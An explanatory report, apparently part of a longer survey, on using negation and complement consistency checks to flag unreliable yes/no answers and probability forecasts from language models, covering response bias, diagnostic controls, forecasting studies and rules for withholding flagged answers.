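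Stacked negations were much harder. Fifty of the questions were about simple facts, such as whether cats are mammals, and had versions with two or three negations. Each question and its versions formed a family, which counted as consistent only if all five answers were correct. GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 50% of these families without reasoning, which doesn't mean that half of its answers were wrong, and on 94% with its reasoning effort set to high. But on questions about "all" and "some", reasoning lowered the share of consistent families from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, always wrongly. A negation check that allows a third answer could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to negation.

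Smaller models handle a single "not" poorly when the material is harder. Seo and colleagues ran NegHalu, their test of how well models spot false statements, on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the largest part of the dataset fell from 74% on the original statements to 51% on the negated ones, about the same as guessing. Worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help.

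The errors were also uneven across true and false statements. Across the four models, 82% of the false negated statements got the right verdict, but only 14% of the true ones did. The models called most negated statements false, regardless of whether they were true. In a negation check, a model with this habit would correctly reject a false claim but wrongly reject its true negation, so it would fail the check even though its original answer was right. If the claim were true, its negation would be false, and the same habit would help the model pass.

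### When a model leans towards yes or no

A model can also give the same answer to a question and its negation because it tends to say yes, or tends to say no, regardless of the question. In this case, it may have understood the negation.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, found a lean towards rejection in a test that involved no "not". They gave models a passage and a statement of the form "The answer to the question … is yes", and separately the same statement ending in "no". Exactly one of the two was true. Every model rejected the true version more often than it accepted the false one:

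| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

The difference between ChatGPT's two rates means that it rejected both statements in at least 24% of pairs. The models also tended to be more confident when they wrongly answered "false" than when they wrongly answered "true". A high probability therefore doesn't rule out that an answer came from a bias toward "false".

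A model that leans toward "no" may favor the word itself rather than disagreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. When GPT-4o had to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the second label for 1,265 of 3,394 English questions. When the same questions asked for a yes or no, it answered no 2,145 times. "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" also produced more noes than the neutral form, although a no now meant that the clause was valid. Four of the five models showed this pattern. German and Polish showed no clear pattern, so a lean measured in one language may not hold in another.

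Other models lean towards answering yes. Hasan and colleagues measured the accuracy of 29 models separately on questions where yes was correct and questions where no was correct, and scored each model by the lower of the two. A model that always answers yes gets zero on this measure, even if most of the right answers are yes. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than random guessing. The direction of the lean varied between models, and the results for Qwen3.8-27B showed that it can also vary between two ways of reading the same model's answers.

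When a model leans toward answering yes or no, the share of flagged answers that are wrong depends on what people ask. If the model accepts both a claim and its negation, its original yes is wrong exactly when the claim is false. Suppose a yes-leaning model accepts both for 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and never rejects both. The share of its flagged answers that are wrong then rises with the share of false claims it is asked about.

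| True claims among those asked about | Flags per 1,000 claims | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 18% |
| 50% | 150 | 67% |
| 20% | 180 | 89% |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. Precision can exceed one half here because, when most claims are false, most of their negations are true, so a model that leans towards yes answers the negated questions correctly more often than the original ones. If a model instead answers no to both questions, its flags are most reliable when most claims are true.

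Researchers often build tests with equal numbers of true and false claims. If users later ask mostly about true claims, the precision measured on such a test could be several times too high for a yes-leaning model. It is better to measure failure rates separately for true and false claims, and to count flags for accepting both a claim and its negation separately from flags for rejecting both. Researchers can then calculate the precision for any other mix of claims as in the table.

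### Controls that separate a misread negation from a wrong belief

Suppose a model says yes to "Is it true that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika?" and also says yes when "deeper" is changed to "not deeper". A few extra questions can help show whether it misread the negation, leans towards yes or is unsure about the lakes. None of the studies above ran all of these controls on the same flags, so the order below is based on reasoning rather than measured results.

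A tester can estimate how often misread negations cause false alarms by using facts that the model surely knows, such as well-known capitals that it gets right in several wordings. The tester negates these facts and reads the answers in the same way as for the real claims. Since the original answers are right, every failure is a false alarm. If almost none of these pairs fail, misread negations probably explain few of the real flags. If the pairs fail as often as the real claims do, the flags carry almost no information. The estimate is rough, because simple sentences are easier to negate than most real claims, while Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that models may mishandle negation more often when they are confident.

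The next step is to paraphrase the original question for each flagged claim, for example as "Does Lake Baikal have a greater maximum depth than Lake Tanganyika?" If the answer changes to no, the model's answer depends on the wording, and the flag is a real warning about the original answer. Such changes should be rare when a model has learned the fact. GPT-5.4-mini's answers were 98.7% consistent when Gu and Chen put their questions into the passive voice. If the answer stays the same, the flag is more likely to come from the negated question or from the model's lean towards one answer. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model has learned the fact, because a model that leans towards yes would also answer yes to the paraphrase.

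The third control is a double negation: "Is it false that Lake Baikal is not deeper than Lake Tanganyika?" The correct answer is the same as for the original question. If the model gave a stable answer to the paraphrase but a different one here, it is probably mishandling the negative wording, and the flag is probably a false alarm. The same answer here doesn't confirm the flag, because the model may have handled both negatives correctly or ignored both, or it may just tend to answer yes.

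The fourth is to phrase the complement without "not": "Is Lake Tanganyika at least as deep as Lake Baikal?" If the model now answers no, the contradiction is gone, and the word "not" probably caused it. If it still answers yes, something else caused the contradiction, as with Li and colleagues' Qwen model, which was no more consistent without the word. A cleared answer still carries the ordinary risk of error, because a model with a firm false belief would also contradict itself only when it misread the "not".

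Finally, if the model gives probabilities, a checker can subtract half of the model's average signed sum gap from each one. If the average over many pairs is +0.20, a pair of 72% and 56% becomes 62% and 46%. That pair passes the yes/no check, so an answer lean is enough to explain the original flag. If the model still accepts both the claim and its negation after the subtraction, something about this particular claim is causing the contradiction, and doubt about the original answer becomes a more likely explanation.

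The subtraction is accurate only if the lean affects both answers equally, which isn't always true. The average also has to come from similar claims, because the lean can be stronger on some kinds of claims than on others.

### Sorting 100 flags

Suppose a model answers 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. It fails the negation check on 100 claims, and 25 of those flags mark wrong answers.

The person running the check first tries it on 200 facts that the model can surely recall, and 8 of them (4%) fail. At that rate, misread negations would produce about 40 false alarms in 1,000 claims. With only 200 facts, the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%, or about 20 to 80 false alarms. This control estimates the number of false alarms in the whole batch but doesn't show which flags they are.

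The other four controls sort the individual flags. Each flag goes through them in order until one explains it. The person then looks up the correct answers to see how well the sorting worked.

| Result | Flags | Wrong original answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes when paraphrased | 25 | 11 | The model is unsure |
| The answer changes under a double negation | 20 | 2 | Misread negation |
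| The contradiction disappears without "not" | 22 | 2 | Misread negation |
| The contradiction disappears after subtracting the average gap | 15 | 3 | Answer lean |
| The contradiction remains | 18 | 7 | Doubtful or wrong belief |

According to the controls, 42 flags came from misread negations, close to the 40 expected from the known facts. A much higher number would suggest that the controls cleared flags too easily or that the real claims were harder to negate than the known facts.

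If the person keeps only the first and last groups, 43 flags remain, and 18 of them (42%) mark wrong answers, compared with 25% before. Clearing the other 57 flags also removes them from 7 of the 25 wrong answers that the check had caught. Those 7 are 12% of the cleared answers, close to the model's base error rate of 10%.

Sorting takes 230 extra calls if the person stops asking about a claim once a control has explained its flag: 100 paraphrases, 75 double negations and 55 complements without "not". The known facts take another 400 calls. The person should choose the wordings before seeing any results and ask each one only once. A model that is guessing has an even chance of passing the control without "not", so if the person keeps trying new versions until one passes, almost every flag will look like a false alarm.

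## Complement checks on forecasts

A complement check, which is a negation check on a forecast, gives a result the same day, while the outcome may not be known for years. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 sets of related questions that nobody can grade until 2028, so that researchers could test forecasters on them immediately.

A user would like to know which forecasts to distrust, but most of the research examines whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate overall, or whether making forecasts agree improves them. Accuracy here means the Brier score, where lower is better and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

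### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Fluri and colleagues took 175 pairs of questions from Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions, leaving out any due to resolve before 2025. In one pair, the first question was whether more than half of the US Senate would be women in 2035, and the second was whether half or fewer would be. They asked the model each question at least three times and used the median answer.

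The sum gap was above 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and in 10.9% for GPT-4. The average gaps were 0.34 and 0.10. GPT-4 did better partly because GPT-3.5-turbo often misread "not". Since none of the events had happened yet, the researchers couldn't test whether the pairs with large gaps contained the worse forecasts.

The models were then told to write out the opposite question before answering, consider both questions, and make sure the two probabilities summed to one. The share of large gaps fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for GPT-4 and from 52.6% to 37.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

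The prompt did not reliably improve GPT-4's results on other checks. With the prompt, the share of questions on which GPT-4's answers to different wordings varied by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Large violations of Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. In a repeat of the experiment with more randomness in the model's answers, both figures fell with the prompt. The prompt seems to have fixed only the relation it mentioned, since a more coherent picture of the future should have improved the other checks too. Passing a check is weaker evidence of a sound forecast when the instructions told the model how to pass.

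### Are more consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues used questions that had already resolved, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. One set of questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. They tested eight models, most both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and excluded any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%.

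The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with a worse Brier score across forecasters. Each range covers two inconsistency measures, the arbitrage score and the test that allows for simulated sampling noise.

| Relation that the check tests | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement sum to one | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.24 |
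| Conditional probabilities multiply correctly | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |

On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the complement check were, if anything, slightly more accurate. But with at most 15 forecasters, a correlation weaker than about ±0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so the negative correlations are compatible with no relationship.

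The conditional check was a better guide to accuracy on both sets. If a forecaster gives a politician a 50% chance of the nomination, and a 60% chance of the presidency given the nomination, it should give a 30% chance of the politician winning both. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the complement check but fails this one, because it should answer 25% for winning both. That may be one reason the conditional check did better.

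More capable models also tend to do better at everything, including consistency. Paleka and colleagues point this out, and they measured how well the models' error rates on college-level exam questions correlated with their Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news articles. The complement check therefore predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than an unrelated exam did for the forecasting sites, and less well than the exam did for the news articles.

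Stronger evidence comes from newer models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate calls, about all 14 events that those ranges can form, which are seven events and their complements. They measured incoherence as the profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For a single complement pair, this is half the sum gap. If a model gives an event 80% and its complement 50%, a trader can sell half a unit of each bet for 65 cents in total, pay out 50 cents whatever happens, and keep 15 cents.

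The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

This measure covers every logical relation among the 14 events, so the result doesn't show how well complement checks would do alone. Some models' training data may also have included the stock prices, which would make those models both more accurate and more coherent. Incoherence depended on details of the prompt as well. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the request included the sentence "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether the ranking of models would stay the same after such changes.

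### From ranking forecasters to doubting a forecast

Even a perfect correlation across forecasters wouldn't show that a failed pair means the forecast is bad. Suppose three forecasters each answer 100 questions, and a forecast counts as wrong if it is on the wrong side of 50%.

| Forecaster | Pairs that fail | Wrong forecasts among failed pairs | Wrong forecasts among passing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
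| A | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The check ranks the three forecasters correctly by accuracy, because the less consistent ones are less accurate. But someone who uses only forecaster B learns nothing about a forecast's accuracy from a failed pair. Pooling all 300 questions would hide this, because about 22% of the forecasts in failed pairs would be wrong, compared with 19% in passing pairs. That difference would arise only because more of the failed pairs come from forecaster C.

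A failed pair could also be a useful warning for every forecaster in a group even if the less consistent forecasters were no less accurate overall, so the negative correlations on the news questions don't show that failed pairs are uninformative.

To learn whether forecasts that fail the complement check are less accurate, researchers need to compare failing and passing pairs from the same forecaster. *Latent Coherence* made a similar comparison for seven models, using a different rule of probability. It found larger errors where mismatches were larger, partly for mechanical reasons.

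On real outcomes, even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% but only 0.0475 for a forecast of 95%. If a forecaster's large sum gaps occur mostly near 50%, as they did for Jev in Li and colleagues' tests, the forecasts in failed pairs will have worse Brier scores even if nothing is wrong with them. A fair test therefore has to compare failed and passing pairs with similar forecasts, to see whether the check adds information beyond the probability the user already has.

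### Betting forecasts against each other

If inconsistent forecasts contain errors, it seems that making them agree should remove some. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model about an event and its complement, worked out the trade that defines the arbitrage score, and replaced the model's probability for the event with the trader's.

The corrected forecasts can still disagree with each other. To correct the forecast for the complement, the procedure asks about the complement's own complement, and the model may answer that question differently from the original. The researchers therefore applied the procedure to its own output, for up to four rounds. These are the results on the news questions:

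| | No correction | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement pairs that fail | 43% | 33% | 9% |
| Conditional checks that fail | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.201 |

The complement pairs became much more consistent, but the forecasts became less accurate and did worse on the conditional check. Using a paraphrase instead of the complement improved the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.176 after one round, and using a related event that might serve as evidence improved it to 0.172. Across all versions, the researchers saw no reliable gain in accuracy.

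Combining two forecasts cancels some of their random errors, and it helps most when both are about equally good. A paraphrase is probably about as easy to answer as the original question. But if the model forecasts complements less accurately, combining a good forecast with the complement's forecast can make it worse.

### Reading the reasoning behind each forecast

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several repairs on a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. They used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026 in ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. The researchers restricted the search to pages published before each question. Their averages give the two groups of questions equal weight.

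For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, including a complement, a chain of nested events (such as winning by at least 1% and winning by at least 5%) and, for some questions, a list of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen. Groups averaged about seven questions. Another language model checked the logic, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 50 approved complements they read.

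GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read a group of questions with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasons, and to produce a new probability for each question. The training rewarded accuracy on the original questions and consistency within the group, and penalized large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

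The Brier score on the original questions improved by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. The negation squared error, which is the average of (p + q − 1)², fell by 89%, from 0.0468 to 0.0052. Squaring makes the percentage drop look larger. The root-mean-square gap between p + q and 1 fell by about two thirds, from about 0.22 to 0.07.

The researchers compared this method with simpler ones and with versions that lacked one of its parts:

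| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in negation squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −89% |
| No reward for consistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −72% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −85% |
| GPT-5.1 reads the reasoning, without special training | −5.8% | −22% |
| Average of ten runs, with no second model | −6.6% | −76% |
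| Smallest changes that make all the numbers agree | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 makes the numbers agree, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that achieved perfect agreement were among the least helpful for accuracy. One improved accuracy by 2.8%, and the other made the forecasts worse. Both also had to satisfy constraints on nested events and lists of alternatives, so the 2.8% doesn't isolate the effect of the complement constraint.

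Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 40%, and of winning by at least 5% at 50%. These forecasts contradict each other, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Moving both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the right answers were 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse. The numbers don't show which forecast to trust, but the reasoning behind them might, for example if only one was based on recent polls.

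The other rows support this explanation. Without the reasoning, the trained model's forecasts were still far more consistent than the originals, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Without the reward for consistency, or without any related questions, accuracy was about as good as with the full method. The researchers argue that improving both consistency and accuracy requires all three parts, but their results suggest that the reasoning improved accuracy and that agreement between forecasts contributed little to it. The average of ten runs gained somewhat less than the full method, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

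### What the complement adds by itself

Yuan and colleagues also scored GPT-5.1's forecasts for the complements, whose outcomes follow from those of the original questions. GPT-5.1 is a strong forecaster, but its Brier score was about 16% worse on the complements (0.1765) than on the originals (0.1517), even though it had the same search tool and the questions were logically equivalent.

These figures are enough to work out what would have happened if the researchers had made only the complement pairs agree. Averaging the original forecast with the one that the complement implies lowers the pair's average Brier score by a quarter of the squared sum gap, and leaves both forecasts with the same score:

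(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 = 0.1524.

The forecasts for the complements, which the researchers asked about only for the check, would improve from 0.1765 to 0.1524, while those for the original questions would get slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1524. The 2.8% gain from making all the forecasts consistent therefore probably came from the nested events and the lists of alternatives.

A user could instead give the original forecast more weight. The best fixed weights for these questions, about 76% for the original and 24% for the complement, would improve the Brier score by 1.7%, but nobody could have known those weights before the outcomes were known.

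Repeating the original question would have been a better use of the extra call than asking the negated one. Averaging ten runs reduces the random part of the squared error to a tenth, and it lowered the Brier score by 0.0100, so random variation had contributed about 0.0111. Averaging two runs would remove half of that, improving the Brier score by 3.6% to about 0.146.

Random variation also explains most of the gaps. Averaging ten runs reduced the negation squared error from 0.0468 to 0.0112, which implies that about 85% of it came from differences between runs. Random variation may also explain why the gap is linked to errors in the original forecasts. The average product of the original error (the forecast minus the outcome) and the signed gap is 0.0110. Random variation in the original forecast would produce about 0.0111 by itself, because it affects both the error and the gap. Apart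 from that, the gap gave no detectable indication of whether the original forecast was too high or too low. The estimate is rough because it combines several averages, each with sampling error.

GPT-OSS-120B varied less than GPT-5.1, probably because it had no search tool, while GPT-5.1 could find different articles each time. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, and averaging its answers made them only a little more coherent. For a system like this, repeating a question would rarely reveal anything, but asking its complement might still expose an inconsistency.

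These calculations are about the direction of the error. A large gap could still mark a forecast as unreliable without showing which way to move it. Yuan and colleagues' averages can't be used to test this, because they don't separate the pairs with large gaps from the rest. A single threshold for both market and dataset questions would flag mostly market forecasts, even though these were more accurate on average. The typical gap was 0.28 on the market questions and 0.13 on the dataset questions, while the Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.158.

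## Withholding yes/no answers that fail the check

When a yes/no answer fails its negation check, the options are to give the answer anyway, ask again or withhold it. There is no middle answer to settle on, as there is with two conflicting probability forecasts. Abstention means withholding an answer, and coverage is the share of questions that still get one.

### The rule

1. Ask the model about the claim and record its answer.
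2. Ask about the negation in a separate call, with the same instructions and answer format.
3. Compare the two answers, using a mismatch threshold chosen in advance if they are probabilities.
4. If the pair passes, give the original answer.
5. If it fails, note whether the model accepted both statements or rejected both. Withhold the answer only if that kind of failure picked out enough wrong answers in an earlier test on labelled questions.
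6. Before withholding, it may be worth asking a paraphrase of the original question once, in a fresh call. If the answer changes, withhold it. If it stays the same, the negated question is more likely to have caused the failure, so give the original answer.

The paraphrase in step 6 shouldn't mention the contradiction or ask whether the model is sure. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, warns that models abandon any answer, right or wrong, after a simple challenge.

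Wording can also change how often a model declines to answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 percentage points more often if the user insisted on a claim. Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often after a confident reply.

A model that withholds a yes or no can still respond. One prompt in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) has a "cautious mode", in which the model answers but briefly signals its uncertainty.

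### When withholding pays

In the first section's example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong. It fails the check on 200 questions, and 50 of its original answers to those are wrong. Withholding all 200 answers reduces coverage to 80% and lowers the error rate from 15% to 12.5%, because 100 of the remaining 800 answers are wrong. Withholding them also removes 150 right answers along with the 50 wrong ones.

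Whether to withhold the flagged answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −k and a withheld answer scores 0. Withholding the flagged answers gives up 150 points from right answers and avoids losing 50 × k points from wrong ones, so it beats answering everything only if k is above 3.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer everything | Withhold flagged answers | Answer nothing |
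|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 600 | 0 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 7 | −200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −650 | −300 | 0 |

When k is above 7, even the answers that pass do more harm than good, so it is better not to use the model at all. The rule is therefore the best of the three options only when k is between 3 and 7.

Every question needs a second call, which narrows this range. If a call costs c, in units where a right answer is worth 1, the rule beats answering everything when the penalty k is above 3 + 20c and beats answering nothing when k is below 7 − 10c. At c = 0.05, the range is 4 to 6.5. If c is above about 0.13, the check isn't worth running at any penalty.

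*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) uses the same kind of score with k = 1, so a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. Withholding answers therefore raises the score only if more than half of the withheld answers are wrong. A negation check meets that condition only when the model answers the negated questions more accurately than the originals.

A wrong yes can also do much more or less harm than a wrong no. If the question is "Is this mushroom safe to eat?", a wrong yes could kill someone, while a wrong no wastes a mushroom. A cautious system might therefore withhold the original yes when the model answers yes to both the question and its negation, but still give the original no when the model answers no to both.

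### Accepting both and rejecting both

The 200 flags could also contain two groups with very different error rates. Suppose the model accepted both statements in 150 pairs and rejected both in 50:

| Result of the check | Right original answers | Wrong original answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 700 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Accepts both | 130 | 20 | 13.3% |
| Rejects both | 20 | 30 | 60% |

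Withholding only the 50 answers where the model rejected both the claim and its negation leaves coverage of 95% and an error rate of 12.6%, almost as low as the rate from withholding all 200 flagged answers. This is worthwhile whenever k is above 0.67. The other 150 flagged answers are wrong slightly less often than the average answer, so withholding them is worse than withholding answers at random. With a different model or different claims, accepting both could be the more useful warning.

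A model may also answer no to both a question and its negation because it lacks the relevant information. Asked whether the mayor of a small town owned a dog in 1974, it may answer no because it has no evidence that the mayor did. It may then answer no to the negated question because it has no evidence that the mayor didn't. The first no could be correct, but a user would take it to mean that the mayor had no dog, so it is better to withhold it and explain that the model seems to lack the information.

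That explanation doesn't fit models like the ones Seo and colleagues tested, which called most negated statements false whether or not they were true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that models are more suggestible about claims they often get wrong. Accepting both a claim and its negation can therefore be a sign of ignorance too.

Some questions can't be answered with the information given, such as whether 50 milligrams of a drug is the right dose for a dog of unknown weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a collection with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. A negation check may not catch these failures, because a model that assumes a weight for the dog without saying so can answer the question and its negation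 consistently.

### Testing the rule on labelled answers

Anyone planning to use the rule should first test it on questions that have known answers and resemble the ones users will ask. The results go into a table like the one above, with right and wrong original answers counted separately for pairs that pass, pairs where the model answers yes to both questions, and pairs where it answers no to both. Flag precision and flag recall can be calculated from those counts.

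If the model gives probabilities, the tester can rank the pairs by mismatch and calculate the error rate after withholding the worst 5%, 10% and 20%. This shows how much accuracy the tester gains by withholding more answers. The tester should choose the threshold on one half of the sample and test it on the other, since a threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it.

The tester should also count true and false claims separately. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 claims in the example were true, but users later asked about equal numbers of true and false claims. If the model failed the check as often as before on each kind, the share of wrong answers would rise from 13% to 26% where it accepted both the claim and its negation, and fall from 60% to 39% where it rejected both.

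Small samples can make the rule look much better or worse than it is. If 50 of 200 flagged answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 19% to 31%, so the break-even penalty could be anything from 2.2 to 4.1. If the tester labels only 200 questions and 10 of 40 flagged answers are wrong, the interval runs from about 14% to 40%. That includes the base error rate of 15%, so flagged answers might be wrong no more often than answers overall.

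Lower error among the remaining answers isn't enough to show that the rule is worth using. The tester should compare it with other ways of withholding the same number of answers:

- **At random.** In the example, 200 randomly chosen answers would include about 30 wrong ones, and the error rate would stay at 15%. The check removes 20 more wrong answers than this.
- **By lowest stated confidence.** If the model's 200 least confident answers included 70 wrong ones, withholding them would lower the error rate to 10%, without a second call.
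- **By repeating the question.** Withholding answers that change when the model gets the same question again costs as many calls as the negation check.

A second call can be a worse guide to whether an answer is correct than the confidence the model has already stated. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812 on questions about tables. Asking it in a separate call whether its answer was correct gave 0.507, about the same as guessing. For small open-weight models, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends the probability of the model's own answer as a strong baseline when token probabilities are available. When users can see only the text, it suggests contradiction-based methods for short answers.

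The remaining answers still need checking, since 100 of them are wrong in the example. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a widely memorized misconception consistently and confidently. A stricter threshold or more repetitions might therefore miss this kind of error.

### Published tests

There seems to be no published test of this rule on BoolQ or StrategyQA, two widely used sets of yes/no questions. Results from Song and colleagues imply that ChatGPT rejected both statements in at least 24% of StrategyQA pairs, so coverage under the rule would have been at most 76%. For GPT-4, the limit is 92%. The tendency to reject statements was weaker on BoolQ.

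Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They took 400 questions from each of two benchmarks, GPQA (expert-written science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and paired half with right answers and half with wrong ones. A model then had to say whether it could verify each answer and, separately, whether it could refute it. They asked each question three times and used the majority response. The system withheld its verdict if the model said it could both verify and refute the answer, or could do neither.

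A model can truthfully say that it can neither verify nor refute something, so this method isn't quite a negation check. The researchers compared the method with simply asking whether the answer was true or false. They scored both by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers.

| Models and benchmark | F1, single question | F1, with withholding | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
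| Three larger models, GPQA | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| Three larger models, SimpleQA | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| Three smaller models, GPQA | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| Three smaller models, SimpleQA | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The method used about twice as many tokens and withheld 41–50% of the verdicts. Withholding at random should leave F1 about the same, so the improvement suggests that the withheld answers were wrong more often than average. But the researchers didn't compare this method with withholding the least confident answers.

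F1 rose in 31 of the 36 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. Three of the five exceptions came from GPT-4o Mini on GPQA. With step-by-step reasoning, its F1 fell from 0.444 to 0.400 even though it withheld more than half of its verdicts. It judged nearly all the remaining answers to be wrong.

Allen and colleagues interpret doing both as a conflict in the model's knowledge and doing neither as a lack of knowledge. They argue that rewording a statement can't resolve the first kind of failure. Their own results make this doubtful. When asked directly on SimpleQA, GPT-4o did both in 5.8% of cases and neither in 20.2%. When told to reason first, it did both in 56.0% of cases and never did neither. The model's knowledge was the same under both prompts, so the prompt must have strongly affected how it failed.

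Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, used a negation check to withhold fewer answers. They gave models 204 logic problems from the FOLIO dataset. For each problem, the models had to decide whether the premises made a hypothesis true, made it false or left it open. The models often answered "unknown" when the premises settled the question. The premises and hypotheses were formulas, so negating them was straightforward.

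The method queries the model about the hypothesis and its negation, and accepts the answers if they are consistent and not both "unknown". Otherwise, it queries the model again about any statement that got an "unknown". If only one statement then has a definite answer, the method infers the other answer from it. If both answers are still "unknown", it queries the model about whether each statement follows from the premises, and gives a verdict only if exactly one does. If two definite answers contradict each other, the method uses another call to choose between them.

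GPT-5.2 went from 69 right and 18 wrong definite answers to 78 right and 16 wrong, so the method helped whatever the penalty k for a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 30 right and 20 wrong to 52 right and 32 wrong. If "unknown" scores zero, that change raises the score only when k is below about 1.8. The method needed four to five calls per problem on average, and the researchers didn't test whether repeating the original question as many times would have done as well. They also didn't report how often the final call chose correctly between contradictory answers, which are the cases where the rule in this section would withhold an answer.

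### Adding an "I don't know" option

Another way to test an answer is to change the options instead of negating the question. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, had four small models answer multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra option. They withheld the original answer if the model chose anything different the second time. This cut wrong answers from 40.25% of all questions to 20.12%, but it also withheld right answers to about 9% of all questions.

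The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one benchmark, Qwen switched 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to other options. Second Guess may therefore work mainly because the model is asked a second time, but the researchers didn't compare it with repeating the question unchanged. They did compare it with withholding answers when the model's token probabilities were spread out. About 64% of the answers withheld that way were wrong, compared with 68% of those withheld by Second Guess. The probability method withheld fewer than half as many answers, so the two methods' error rates after withholding aren't directly comparable.

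Letting the model decide when to abstain is less reliable on true/false questions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third option to questions that all had a true or false answer. Three recent models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers asked those questions again without the option, the models got about 66% right.

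Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The effect was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared on multiple-choice questions. Anyone using a negation check should therefore test the effect of an "Unknown" option before adding it to either question.

These abstentions still carried some information, because the models were wrong on about 34% of the questions they had declined, compared with 21% of all questions. The same comparison is possible for the other methods and for *DRIFT* (2026), which estimates the risk of a wrong answer from the model's hidden states before it answers. The figures for Allen and colleagues are rough, because they rest on treating F1 as accuracy and on assuming that the verdicts the system kept match those from the single question.

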